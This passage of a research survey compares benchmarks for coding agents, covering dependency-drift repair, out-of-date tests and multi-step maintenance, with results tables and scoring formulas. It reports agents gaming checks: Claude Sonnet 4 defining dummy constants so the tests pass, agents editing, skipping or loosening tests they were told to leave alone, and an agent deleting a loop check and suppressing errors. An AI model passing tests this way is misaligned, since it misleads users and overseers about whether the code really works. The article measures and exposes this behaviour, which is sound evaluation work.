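Another option is to repeat some tasks, called anchor tasks, from one month to the next. If 40 of the January tasks appear again in June, and A solved 20 of them while B solves 22, B's lead on the anchors is 5 points. Nobody has to run A again if the harness is the same. But an estimate from 40 tasks is rough. If the two models get different results on ten of them, the standard error of B's lead is about 8 points. By June, B may also have trained on the public fixes for the January tasks, which would exaggerate its lead. Replacing a few anchors each month limits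 this problem, but each replacement weakens the link to the earliest scores.

Builders can also estimate the difficulty of the tasks statistically. A simple model gives each AI model an ability $a$ and each task a difficulty $d$, and assumes that the chance of success is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-d)}}$$

Suppose several other models attempted both sets, and their typical score rose from 50% in January to 57% in June. If every task within a month is equally difficult, the June tasks are 0.28 units easier than the January ones under the formula. B's 60% in June puts its ability 0.41 units above the June difficulty, or about 0.12 units above the January difficulty. The builders would therefore expect B to solve 53% of the January tasks, compared with A's 50%. They can make this estimate without running A again or testing B on the January tasks.

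This method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. A model that is strong on web frameworks and weak on numerical code would break that assumption if the mix of projects changed. The method also needs results from many models on each task. A database from the Stanford AIMS Lab has such results for Multi-SWE-bench, where, for example, 40% of the agents fixed one bug in a web interface library. For SWE-rebench, the database covers 6,271 tasks but only one agent, so a failure could mean that the task is hard for every agent or only for that one.

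Finally, builders can publish versioned snapshots, which are dated sets of tasks that never change. A and B can then both attempt the January snapshot, and anyone can repeat the test later. Andriushchenko (2026), in *SWE-rebench leaderboard*, released 860 tasks this way in June 2026, divided by month, with a stored environment image for each task. Someone has to store and maintain those images. Once published, a snapshot is also an ordinary fixed benchmark, so B's score on it may reflect memorized fixes and can't show how well B handles newer work.

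Comparing scores on a snapshot requires a record of which tasks each evaluator used. Epoch AI evaluates models on 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and notes that OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. A model that solves 75% of 477 tasks would score 71.6% on the full set if it failed the other 23, and 76.2% if it solved them.

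## Repair after dependencies or tested behaviour change

A program that nobody has edited can still break when its dependencies change. Most benchmarks prevent these changes, but in a few the agent has to repair the broken program. In another group of benchmarks, developers change the program itself, which leaves the tests out of date, and the agent has to repair the tests.

### How unedited code breaks

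The call `numpy.product([2, 3, 4])` returns 24 in NumPy 1.26 but raises an error in NumPy 2, which removed that name and kept the shorter `numpy.prod`. Fujii and colleagues use this example in their guidelines for repairing such failures. The right repair is to replace `numpy.product` with `numpy.prod`.

Dependency drift differs from an ordinary bug, which makes the program misbehave even in the environment its developers wrote it for. It also differs from a badly prepared environment. If NumPy is missing, for instance, installing it fixes the failure without any change to the code. To identify dependency drift, a benchmark's builders test the unedited code with libraries from when it was written, where the tests should pass, and again with current libraries, where they should fail. The builders also have to rule out setup mistakes in the newer environment, for example by checking whether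 the error arises in the project's own code.

Benchmarks of this kind forbid reinstalling the old NumPy. Doing so would also make the tests pass, but it would leave the project on a version that may no longer receive security fixes.

### TimeMachine-bench

To find real cases, Fujii and colleagues started from about 199,000 Python repositories in The Stack v2 and tried to build each suitable one in an old and a new environment. The old environment has the library versions available on the date of the repository's saved commit. The new one has those available on July 31, 2025, with the project's own version limits removed. Both sets come from the same kind of dated package index that SWE-bench-Live uses to keep libraries at their old versions.

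Of the 6,883 repositories whose tests passed in the old environment, 2,535 (36.8%) had at least one failure in the new one, even though many developers set version limits to prevent this. Fujii and colleagues then discarded runs that timed out and errors that arose inside a library, which editing the project usually cannot fix. This left 1,145 repositories. Running the pipeline again with a later date would produce new tasks.

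A researcher with more than eight years of Python experience chose the verified subset of 100 projects and repaired each one by hand to confirm that it could be repaired. The rules allowed only edits to Python files, with no downgrades and no extra packages. The median repair changed two lines. Of the 100 repairs, 64 took under 15 minutes and the other 36 took up to two hours.

In one of these tasks, a program for checking genetics data breaks when the table library pandas is upgraded from version 1.3.5 to 2.3.1. The newer version removes a method for adding rows and two options for reading files. The program stops at the first error, so an agent sees the next problem only after fixing the first.

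Some tests themselves called outdated functions. The researchers applied the human's repairs to those test files in advance, so agents did not need to edit any tests and were barred from doing so.

Each model had up to 100 calls and 10 test runs per task. Fujii and colleagues also measured the share of a model's edited lines that the human had edited. Their published score counts failed tasks as zero, so the last column below divides it by the share of tasks solved to give the average for solved tasks only.

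| Model | Tasks solved, out of 100 | Edited lines that the human also edited, on solved tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 91 | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 91 | 60% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 90 | 78% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87 | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 81% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 76 | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75 | 82% |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 55 | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53 | 83% |
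| Llama-3.3 | 52 | 85% |

The weakest models do well on this measure partly because they solved mostly easy tasks. The measure is also strict, since it counts a valid fix on a different line against the model. GPT-5 scored low because it often misjudged where a range of lines ended when it used the editing tool, and left duplicates behind, such as a second `return` that the program never reaches. Models also tended to add new edits on top of ones that had not helped, instead of undoing them.

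Claude Sonnet 4 made a more worrying repair in a project that uses pysnmp, a library for managing network devices. Some constants had moved to another part of the library. After looking for them in several places, the model defined dummy constants with the right names. The tests passed, but any untested code that needs the real values could now go wrong.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 99% on the verified subset, so the subset can barely distinguish stronger models. The score is high partly because agents could run the tests used to grade them, which SWE-bench hides. Fujii and colleagues also kept only problems that one person could repair within two hours, and they call the results an optimistic upper bound on performance in real projects.

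### RepoRescue and the source-only check

*RepoRescue* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests the same kind of repair on 193 Python and 122 Java repositories. Of the Python projects, 47 had gone at least two years without a commit. The other 146 are snapshots of active projects from just before a maintainer fixed a compatibility problem. The Java projects are all dormant. Each repository passed its own tests in a rebuilt old environment and failed them with Python 3.13 or Java 21 and current libraries.

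The agent receives the failing project without a bug report. A rescue succeeds if no test fails and the number of passing tests stays within 5% of the original, so an agent cannot succeed by deleting most of the tests. Agents were told not to edit tests, but nothing prevented it in the main runs.

Lin and colleagues graded every patch twice. For one of the grades, the source-only check, they removed all edits to test files and reran the old tests to see whether the remaining changes were enough to pass. For two systems, they also repeated the whole experiment with test edits blocked.

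| System, on 193 Python repositories | All edits kept | Test edits removed afterwards | Test edits blocked in a new run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | 51.8% | 49.7% | – |
| Claude Code with GLM-5 | 51.3% | 24.4% | 29.5% |
| Claude Code with Kimi K2.5 | 44.6% | 22.8% | 41.5% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or MiniMax M2.5 | 36.8–51.3% | 19.7–24.4% | – |

Without their test edits, the Claude Code systems are not far ahead of pyupgrade, a rule-based program for rewriting outdated Python, which rescued 14.5% of the repositories by itself. Codex kept nearly all its successes without test edits. It differs from the other systems in both model and harness, so the experiment cannot show which one explains the result.

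Lin and colleagues judged about 90% of the forbidden test edits to be plausible updates rather than attempts to cheat, such as moving tests from the abandoned test program nose to pytest. The other 10% skipped tests or loosened them. Maintainers themselves edited tests in 9.9% of their compatibility fixes.

The project cerberus helps explain why Kimi K2.5 did much better when it could not edit tests. Both the project's code and one of its tests import `pkg_resources`, a module missing from the modern environment. Agents updated the code and the test together, so reverting the test edit afterwards left a test that could not run. With test edits blocked, Kimi K2.5 instead added a small replacement file named `pkg_resources.py`, and the old test worked. Reverting test edits afterwards therefore underestimates what an agent can do when it knows it has to leave the tests alone.

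But chance probably also contributed to the 41.5%, because each system made only one attempt in each setting. Kimi K2.5 rescued 80 repositories in the blocked run. In its first run, 44 rescues had held up under the source-only check, and in the blocked run it recovered 24 more that had depended on test edits. At least 12 of the 80 must therefore be repositories it had not rescued at all the first time. By the same arithmetic, GLM-5 lost at least 9 repositories that it had previously rescued through source edits alone.

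On the Java repositories, Kimi K2.5 led with 83.6% when all edits counted, ahead of Codex at 74.6% and GLM-5 at 54.1%. When only source edits counted, Codex led with 71.3%, ahead of Kimi K2.5 at 62.3% and GLM-5 at 47.5%. In six cases, Codex's test edits broke a project that its source edits had repaired. The Java rates are not comparable with the Python ones because the researchers updated the Java projects' build settings before the agents started.

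The systems differed most on repairs that had to fit together across a whole codebase. Codex passed all 14 Python repositories labeled as needing such repairs, while no Claude Code system passed more than two. However, the labels are based on successful repairs. If only Codex repaired a repository, its patch presumably determined the label, so its perfect score would be partly a result of the labeling method.

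### When the tests are out of date

In TimeMachine-bench and RepoRescue, code counts as correct if it passes the tests. But when developers deliberately change what a program does, the new code may be right and the old tests wrong. *TESTEVO-BENCH* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2026) uses such changes for 746 tasks in which an agent writes new tests and 509 in which it updates existing ones. The researchers selected these tasks from 59,950 candidate changes in 152 Java projects, and 91 of those projects contributed tasks.

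The researchers chose tasks by running the old and new tests against the old and new code. In an updating task, the old test passes on the old code and fails on the new code, and the developers' revised test passes on the new code. In a writing task, the developers' new test must pass on the new code and fail on the old code, which shows that it depends on the change.

One test-writing task comes from jCasbin, a library for access permissions. One of the library's functions checks text for the expression `eval(...)`. The function originally accepted only text that contained nothing else, but developers changed it to find the expression anywhere in a longer rule. A test that tries only `eval(test)` passes on both versions, so Wang and colleagues count it as redundant. A test that tries `r_act == p_act && eval(p_sub_rule)` fails on the old code and passes on the new code.

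For updating tasks, the success rate measures only whether the agent's test passes on the new code, so an agent could succeed by deleting the failing check. Two further measures help reveal such empty tests.

Coverage is the share of the relevant lines of code that run during a test. It doesn't measure whether the test checks the result. To compute a mutation score, a program inserts small faults into the code, one at a time, and runs the test on each faulty version. The score is the share of faults that make the test fail.

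If a function's only line is `return age >= 18`, a test that checks that it returns true for age 30 gives 100% coverage. Changing `>=` to `>`, `>=` to `<=`, or 18 to 19 introduces a fault. The test catches only the second of these three faults, because only that one makes the function return false for age 30, so the mutation score is one in three. If the test also checks age 18, it catches all three faults and coverage stays the same.

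TestEvo-Bench plants faults only in lines that the developers added or modified, with at most ten faults per file. The table shows the four agents' results, with mutation scores for the tests that passed.

| Agent | Writing: success | Writing: mutation score | Updating: success | Updating: mutation score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.5% | 56.6% | 74.4% | 44.6% |
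| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.5% | 55.0% | 74.6% | 44.9% |
| SWE-agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.6% | 55.6% | 73.9% | 44.7% |
| SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | 57.1% | 65.6% | 46.0% |

The developers' own tests had mutation scores about as low as the agents'. For the cases where Claude Code's tests passed, the developers' tests caught 54.2% of the faults in writing tasks and 46.2% in updating tasks. Coverage was between 74% and 80% for every agent. The two leading agents failed at writing tasks mostly because their tests were redundant (19.9% for each), rather than because the tests could not run. SWE-agent trailed in writing tasks mainly because it often produced no usable test.

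Developers do this job often, so its cost matters. If tasks that cost more than $1 count as failures, the share of individual tests that Claude Code writes successfully falls from 70.6% to 44.2%, while Gemini CLI's falls only from 71.3% to 69.8%. But the $1 results were calculated from runs with a $3 budget, and agents told they had only $1 might have spent it differently.

Wang and colleagues grouped the tasks by half-year to see whether date affected success. Success at writing tests declined gradually as the tasks became more recent. They write in the abstract that success was materially lower on the newest tasks in general, but in the detailed results, success at updating stayed roughly level, apart from a dip in late 2016 that came from one repository. They suggest that updates follow patterns that change little over the years.

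The decline in writing could mean that the models had seen more of the older tests in training, or that newer code is harder to test. Contamination alone should produce a drop near each model's training cutoff rather than a gradual decline. The tasks stop at the end of 2025, so even the newest may predate some models' training cutoffs. The pipeline can add later tasks, which would allow a better check for contamination.

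*TAM-Eval* (Bruches, Alperovich and colleagues, 2026) covers more languages, with 1,539 scenarios from Python, Java and Go projects. A model has to create tests, repair broken ones or update old ones. The updating tasks pair an earlier version of a test file with the current code. For the repair tasks, the researchers broke tests by inserting errors or having a language model do so. In almost a third of the repair tasks, the test is missing its checks. Such a test may pass before any repair, so a better mutation score is needed to show that the model restored something useful.

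GPT-5 had the highest pass rate, 42.4% with up to three attempts and 30.7% on the first. Its pass rate was 67.8% in Go, 29.3% in Java and 20.4% in Python. On average, it raised coverage by 20.8 percentage points and the mutation score by 11.7. The largest gains came from tasks that start with an empty test file, where any working test improves on zero.

TAM-Eval's 29.3% for Java is far below the leading 77.5% on TestEvo-Bench, but models worked under very different conditions on the two benchmarks. TAM-Eval's models received one code file and its test file, rewrote the whole test file, and saw an error message only after a failed attempt. TestEvo-Bench's newer agents could explore the project and run their tests as they worked.

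Access to relevant code makes a large difference to test repair. *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 500 Java tests that real changes had broken between May 2024 and April 2026. The model repaired 31.4% of them when it saw only the test and the failure message, and 69.0% when it also saw the changed files and some related code. In a sample of about 380 repairs, only about 2% passed by weakening the test.

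They then chose 27 hard cases that GPT-5.4 had failed and gave them to Codex, which can search the project itself. Codex repaired 12 without the extra information and 20 when it received the same information at the start. In one case from the database IoTDB, a change to how the program creates certain objects had broken the test's setup code. Without the extra information, Codex misread the problem and rewrote the part of the test that checks the results.

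### What passing the old tests leaves open

*Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2026 report from Spotify that an automated dependency upgrade had passed its safety checks and then failed in use. An old test suite can miss this kind of failure because it covers only the uses that developers thought to test, often years earlier.

Lin and colleagues measured how often this happens by trying out rescued projects. Of the 47 unmaintained Python projects, 34 had a rescue that passed the old tests. In five of these, the patch did not address the compatibility problem or the project had not needed rescuing. Another seven failed when the researchers installed the package afresh and used it for its intended purpose. The remaining 22 worked, but targeted checks found that the rescue had introduced a new fault in five, such as code that hides every error. Five more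 had faults that the rescue did not cause, which leaves 12 with a relevant repair and no fault found.

Tests can miss a failure that remains after a repair. PyCG, a tool that maps which functions in a Python program call which others, crashed at once under Python 3.13 because it imported a missing module. Fixing the import exposed a second crash, which occurs only when Python loads some of its own files while PyCG is partway through changing how imports work. None of PyCG's 29 tests creates that situation. The researchers found the crash by connecting PyCG to a newer program, as someone might do with an old tool today.

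A drop in test coverage can be a sign that a migration passes by avoiding code instead of repairing it. *FreshBrew* (2025), a benchmark for moving Java 8 projects to newer versions, flags a migration as suspected cheating if coverage falls by more than 5%. This check would miss a wrong value in a line that the tests never ran, like the dummy constants in the pysnmp project.

The old tests may also require behavior that was deliberately changed in the new library. DepBench, by Luo and colleagues, therefore grades agents with hidden tests that developers updated during the upgrade. It has 203 real upgrades in five package systems. In one small upgrade, the file-finding library glob moves from version 8 to 10, and the project has to replace `glob.sync(path)` with `globSync(path)`.

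To confirm that an upgrade caused the failure, they require four results:

- The original project passes its tests.
- With the new library and the updated tests, but without the developers' code repair, it fails.
- With the repair added, it passes.
- With the repair and the updated tests but the old library, it fails again.

The last result prevents an agent from passing by skipping the upgrade. The best system, Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5, completed 100 of the 203 upgrades (49.3%), and 65 were not completed by any system. The most common fault was an incomplete migration, in which the agent changed only some of the affected code.

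That difficulty depends heavily on which upgrades the builders choose and what help they give. *DepRepair* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different benchmark, also called DepBench, with 95 upgrades of ten popular, well-documented libraries. The same model, GPT-5.5, passed 89.5% of them in a single call when it received a short list of migration rules and the places in the code they affected. By contrast, adding the libraries' raw release notes lowered some agents' pass rates by as much as 23 percentage points.

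Updated tests can also be too strict. In one of Luo and colleagues' tasks, a GitLab library switches its IDs to a larger integer type. Two agents converted the IDs back to the old type inside the project, which the library's migration guide explicitly allows, but they failed because the hidden test requires the new type throughout.

Sometimes the old and new tests require conflicting results. In the database ArcadeDB, a query that added one to the largest standard integer used to wrap around to the most negative one, and the old test expected that result. After an upgrade to the query engine, the same query stops with an overflow error, and the updated test requires that error. Codex and Copilot CLI both added code to preserve the old behavior, so they failed the updated test. Under RepoRescue's rule, which uses the old tests, preserving the wrong number would count as a correct repair.

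## Agents that must build on their own earlier changes

A repair that passes the current tests can make the next repair harder. In the pysnmp project, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 used dummy values in place of the real constants, so whoever needed those constants next would find the dummy values instead. A few benchmarks test for this by keeping the agent's edits for later tasks.

### The argument for testing over time

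Chen and colleagues, who built the SWE-CI benchmark, argue that a single-task benchmark gives a brittle, hard-coded fix the same score as a clean, extensible one when both pass the same tests. The difference appears only when someone has to change the code again, so a benchmark can measure maintainability by keeping the agent's code and testing the changes built on top of it.

This argument assumes that such pairs of patches are common enough to matter. In Needle in the Repo, Zhu and colleagues found that 64 of 483 results (13.3%) passed every functional test but failed a hidden check of the code's structure. However, they based the checks on their own idea of good design and did not measure whether the failing code was harder to change later. Maintainers in METR's study would have rejected many patches that passed the tests, though not only for poor code. They covered only 3 of the 12 projects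 in SWE-bench Verified.

Deng and colleagues describe a case from nushell, a command-line program. The task was to report an error when `break` or `continue` is used outside a loop. The developers added a check for whether the code is inside a loop and exempted one known false alarm. The agent deleted the function that determines whether code is inside a loop and suppressed the error in every block of code. The tests still passed because a later step in the program happened to catch the misplaced commands. Anyone who needs that function will now have to write it again.

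Single-task tests almost certainly miss such differences, since they check only what the code does now. It is less clear that later test results reveal them. A later test may fail because the earlier code is hard to extend, but it may also fail for reasons other than maintainability, such as a mistake in the earlier change or the difficulty of the new task.

### SWE-CI: many rounds toward a fixed target

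SWE-CI uses 100 stretches of Python project history, which average 233 days and 71 commits. The agent receives the code from the start of a stretch and the tests for the final version, which is called the target. It has up to 20 rounds to make those tests pass and does not replay the commits one by one.

The procedure imitates continuous integration, the practice of merging small changes often and testing each one automatically. In every round, a program runs the tests and saves the failures. An architect agent reads the failures and the code, then writes up to five requirements that describe the needed behavior without giving any code. A programmer agent then edits the project to meet them. Neither agent may run the tests. The same language model normally fills both roles, so a low score can result from misreading the failures as well as from writing poor code.

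To score a round, Chen and colleagues count the tests that pass. Let $p$ be the number that pass now, $s$ the number that passed at the start and $t$ the number that pass on the target. The normalized change is

$$a = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p-s}{t-s} & \text{if } p \ge s \\[2ex] \dfrac{p-s}{s} & \text{if } p < s \end{cases}$$

It is 1 when the agent has closed the whole gap, 0 when it has made no net progress, and −1 when it has broken every test that passed at the start. EvoScore is a weighted average of the normalized changes $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_N$ after each of $N$ rounds, with $\gamma$ set to at least 1:

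$$\text{EvoScore} = \frac{\gamma a_1 + \gamma^2 a_2 + \dots + \gamma^N a_N}{\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^N}$$

If $\gamma$ is 1, all rounds count equally. A larger $\gamma$ gives later rounds more weight, which is meant to reward agents whose early choices make later work easier.

Suppose the starting code passes 80 tests and the target passes 100. Over three rounds, agent A passes 85, 90 and 100 tests, while agent B passes 96, 96 and 92. Their normalized changes are 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for A, and 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 for B. With $\gamma = 1$, the rounds have equal weight, and B leads by 0.73 to 0.58. With $\gamma = 2$, the rounds have weights of 2, 4 and 8, and A leads by 0.75 to 0.69.

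The scale weights losses less than gains. In this example, four extra passing tests add 0.2, but falling four below the starting point subtracts only 0.05. The count is also a net figure, so when B went from 96 to 92, it may have broken four tests, or broken seven and fixed three.

Chen and colleagues report regressions separately. A regression is a test that used to pass and fails after a change. Most of the 20 models tested avoided regressions from start to finish on fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so on more than half. The measure is demanding because one regression in 20 rounds is enough to fail it. If the risk were the same in each round, a model with a 6.7% chance of causing a regression per round would complete 20 rounds without one only a quarter of the time. Strong models also tend to finish early, which gives them fewer rounds in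 which to cause a regression.

Claude Opus models had the highest EvoScores throughout, and newer models from the same company always beat older ones. Most models met all the requirements in fewer than half of the tasks. As $\gamma$ rose, Kimi, GLM and Qwen models moved up the ranking while MiniMax, GPT and DeepSeek models moved down. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that some companies' models tend to produce maintainable code and others tend to produce quick gains.

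The design doesn't really support that reading. The architect can see every failing target test from the first round, so the agent's early choices don't require it to anticipate unknown requirements. Later rounds only give it more attempts at what is left. Most of the progress comes in the first four rounds, and the remaining requirements are probably the hardest. A model could rise in the ranking at high $\gamma$ simply because it starts slowly and keeps making progress.

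The comparison with human code is more direct evidence. Chen and colleagues calculated a Maintainability Index, which combines measures such as the number of branches in the code, for the tasks that models solved. All 20 models did worse than the developers on this index, although 15 did better on Pylint's checks of conventions such as line length and naming. The models also changed fewer lines than the developers. These results are consistent with the idea that models write patches that do the minimum, but only if the index measures how hard code is to change, which researchers dispute.

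### SWE-Milestone: a graph of dependent tasks

Deng and colleagues wanted agents to receive new requests over time, as developers do, but a project's history isn't divided into suitable requests. A commit may fix a typo or rewrite a subsystem, and a release can bundle hundreds of commits. Commits are also listed by date, which obscures how changes depend on one another.

The tool DeepCommit groups commits into milestones, each with one coherent goal. It takes the commits between two releases and drops those that touch only documentation, tests or configuration. It then traces which commits edited lines from an earlier commit. A language-model agent picks the commits that begin a distinct piece of work, usually fewer than 20, and other agents attach related commits to each. A coordinator makes sure every commit belongs to exactly one milestone.

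DeepCommit next draws an arrow from each milestone to any later milestone that depends on it, for example by calling a function it adds. The arrows form a directed acyclic graph, meaning that no chain of arrows leads back to its start. The tool checks the graph by rebuilding the project with the commits applied in the graph's order instead of by date. If two changes conflict, an arrow is probably missing, and an agent adds it.

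The benchmark has 98 milestones from seven projects in five languages. On average, the developers' solution to a milestone changes 570 lines in 27 files. An agent works on one project in a single long session. It receives each milestone after submitting solutions to all the milestones that come before that one in the graph, whether or not those solutions were right. A program copies each submission and tests the copy elsewhere while the agent continues working on its own code.

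The score for a milestone combines two measures:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{required tests fixed}}{\text{required tests}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{tests fixed} + 1}{\text{tests fixed} + \text{tests broken} + 1}$$

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either is low. An agent that fixes 8 of 10 required tests and breaks 4 others has a recall of 0.8, a precision of 0.69 and a score of 0.74. If it breaks 40 instead, its score falls to 0.30. The average milestone has 17 fail-to-pass tests and 6,218 pass-to-pass tests, so breaking well under 1% of the existing tests can lower a score sharply.

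Leading models scored above 80% when they started each milestone from the developers' code, but the best score was 38.03% when agents had to build on their own code. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved that score with the OpenHands harness. The drop was largest in scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 93.2% to 21.1%. No system fully resolved more than 13.37% of the milestones, and the resolved ones mostly came early.

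Several things besides untidy code contribute to this gap. Deng and colleagues wrote the task descriptions partly by having a strong agent attempt each milestone in isolation and adding essential details the agent had lacked, until leading models reached 80% to 90%. The high isolated score shows that the milestones are solvable, but it is also a product of that process. Continuous runs also differ from isolated ones in the agent's memory, because the harness has to summarize or delete parts of a long session. DeepCommit's choice of commits may also widen the gap. In a comparison on scikit-learn, it kept 201 of the 373 commits that a human annotator had organized, and it tended to drop independent fixes, whose errors would be less likely to spread.

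Deng and colleagues found that agents kept implementing new features at a steady rate throughout a run, while damage to existing features built up. Deng and Chen estimate in *EvoClaw* (the benchmark's original name) that Opus 4.6's score would level off at about 45% however long it continued. They fitted a curve that always levels off eventually, so the estimate is better evidence of a slowdown than of a particular ceiling.

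New work also suffered in the continuous runs. A score above 80% requires a recall of at least 67%, but Opus 4.6 had a recall of about 56% in these runs. Deng and colleagues traced each broken test through the later milestones and found that inherited failures made up a growing share of the problems. They call this accumulation technical debt, a term that usually refers to shortcuts that make future work harder, although much of what they traced consists of bugs because they were tracking failing tests.

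Scores can also drop sharply when agents don't have to build on their own earlier changes. Each task in *SWE-EVO* (2025) starts from the developers' code and combines the changes leading up to a new release. The tasks have an average of 793 pass-to-pass tests. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* reports that GPT-5 with OpenHands resolves 21% of them, compared with 65% on SWE-bench Verified. The average task changes 21 files, so size alone could account for the difference. Measuring the effect of building on an agent's own edits requires keeping the task the same.

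### SWE-Maintain: the same task from two histories

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode is a sequence of three real changes. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, starting once from the developers' earlier patches and once from its own. Both attempts use the same request, model, harness, limits and hidden tests. Each attempt begins in a new session, so only the code carries over.

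If $Y_i^A$ is 1 when the agent succeeds on task $i$ from its own code and 0 when it fails, and $Y_i^D$ is the same for the developers' code, the effect of the agent's history is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i^A - Y_i^D\right)$$

A hard task lowers both results, so its difficulty cancels out in the comparison. Each attempt happens only once, so luck can affect any one pair, but it should average out over many. Both runs start from identical code for the first change in each episode, so the difference there gives an idea of how much results vary by chance. It was 1.8 percentage points in favor of the runs labeled as the agent's own.

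Pan and colleagues also replayed the developers' three patches in order and confirmed that the earlier tests kept passing, except for a few that the developers had deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails during an agent's episode, the agent's code is responsible.

One study tested five harnesses with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Across 1,996 pairs, agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). All ten combinations of harness and model did worse. The loss was 4.0 points on the second task and 7.2 on the third. When success also required every earlier test in the episode to pass, the loss was 14.0 points.

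To find out whether the cause was awkward code or existing errors, Pan and colleagues divided the pairs by the state of the agent's code at the start of the task.

| Agent's code at the start | Pairs | New and earlier tests pass, from developers' code | New and earlier tests pass, from agent's code | Change in solving the new task alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
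| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

Two-thirds of the later tasks began with code that already failed earlier tests, and agents almost never repaired those failures. When the earlier tests passed, the agent's code was about as good a starting point as the developers' code. Pan and colleagues then removed the few tasks that an earlier edit had already solved, along with those they could not check for such edits. On the remaining tasks, agents scored 2.7 points higher by the stricter measure when they started from their own code rather than the developers', with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1. On the new task alone, they scored 1.1 points lower, with an interval that includes a loss of up to 3.8 points.

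When an agent succeeded from both starting points, it typically used only about 3% more tokens on its own code, although awkward code should take more effort to work with. The exception was OpenHands, which used a median of 19% more.

These results confirm that single-task scores overstate how well agents do on a series of tasks, but they weaken the usual explanation. Most of the measured drop in performance came from earlier changes that had failed their own tasks' tests, which an ordinary benchmark would already have marked as unresolved. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, so a feature that the next request might depend on was missing.

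Even the low success rates for whole episodes may reflect ordinary failures on individual tasks. When building on its own code, OpenHands with GPT-5.6-Luna solved 52%, 46% and 56% of the first, second and third tasks. If successes were independent, it would solve all three in 13% of episodes. It completed 24% with every earlier test still passing, which was the highest rate of any system. The rate was presumably above 13% because its successes were concentrated in the easier projects.

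A real project would probably catch more of these errors, because developers add the tests for a fix to the project's test suite, where the next agent can run them. In SWE-Maintain, the tests for earlier tasks stay hidden, so an agent may have no sign that its last change was wrong. But awkward code also has little chance to cause problems in the benchmark, because the median project has only 1,744 lines, the median developer patch changes 17 lines, and an episode ends after three changes. Shortcuts that are harmless at that scale could matter after fifty changes to a large program.

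Other sequential benchmarks could use the paired design. *SWE-Chain* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links package releases so that each upgrade builds on the changes made for the previous one. Also running the same upgrades from the developers' code would give an estimate comparable to SWE-Maintain's, but for larger changes.

### Does cleaner code help later on?

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures the code itself after every step. It has 36 hand-written problems divided into 196 steps, called checkpoints. An agent builds a program from scratch and then extends it as new requirements arrive, with no memory of earlier sessions. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files, then requires support for other languages, search based on code structure, and automatic edits. An agent that writes the first version for Python alone will have a lot to rewrite.

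One of their measures, structural erosion, tracks whether complexity is piling up in a few large functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity ($CC$), which counts the independent paths through a function and grows with each branch. A function's weight, which Orlanski and colleagues call its mass, is

$$\text{mass} = CC \times \sqrt{\text{lines of code}}$$

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. If a program has one 100-line function of complexity 20 (mass 200) and five 25-line functions of complexity 4 (mass 20 each), its erosion is 200/300, or 67%.

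Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' programs and 34% in 473 human-written Python projects. New programs and established projects differ in many ways, so the trend over time is a fairer comparison. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the human projects' histories. In one problem, the main function Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints.

Orlanski and colleagues instructed three models to avoid a list of bad habits, such as writing needlessly long code and over-engineering. The models' code became much cleaner but did not pass more tests.

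| Model | Erosion, ordinary instructions | Erosion, instructions for cleaner code | Checkpoints solved, ordinary | Checkpoints solved, cleaner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64% | 42% | 22 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 28% | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 21% | 29 | 18 |

If later test results and erosion both measured maintainability, cleaner code should have led to more solved checkpoints. Pan and colleagues similarly found that neither the size nor the complexity of an agent's earlier change predicted when the agent would fail a task starting from its own code that it could solve starting from the developers' code. Perhaps these measures miss what makes code hard for an agent to change. A 240-line function may hinder an agent less than it would a person. Or the benefit may take more than a handful of steps to appear. The totals also combine early and late checkpoints, which could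 hide a small gain near the end.

SlopCodeBench confirms that old errors carry forward. In Snorkel AI's November 2026 *SlopCode Bench* ranking, GPT-6 Astra passed 62 of the 196 checkpoints when only the new tests counted, and 32 when all the earlier tests had to pass as well. The 32 is the highest total by the stricter standard, three more than GPT-5.5's. The benchmark is partly hard by design, because its builders removed problems that a leading agent could solve in one attempt. It also has no equivalent of the developers' code to start from, so it cannot show how much of the decline over the course of a problem comes from the agent's earlier choices and how much from harder requirements.

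### Only one recorded future

SWE-CI, SWE-Milestone and SWE-Maintain all take their later tasks from what developers did next. If an agent makes a reasonable choice that differs from the developers' choice, tests written for their version may reject its code. This is a known problem with tests that demand one implementation, but in a sequence of tasks the mismatch can also affect every later task.

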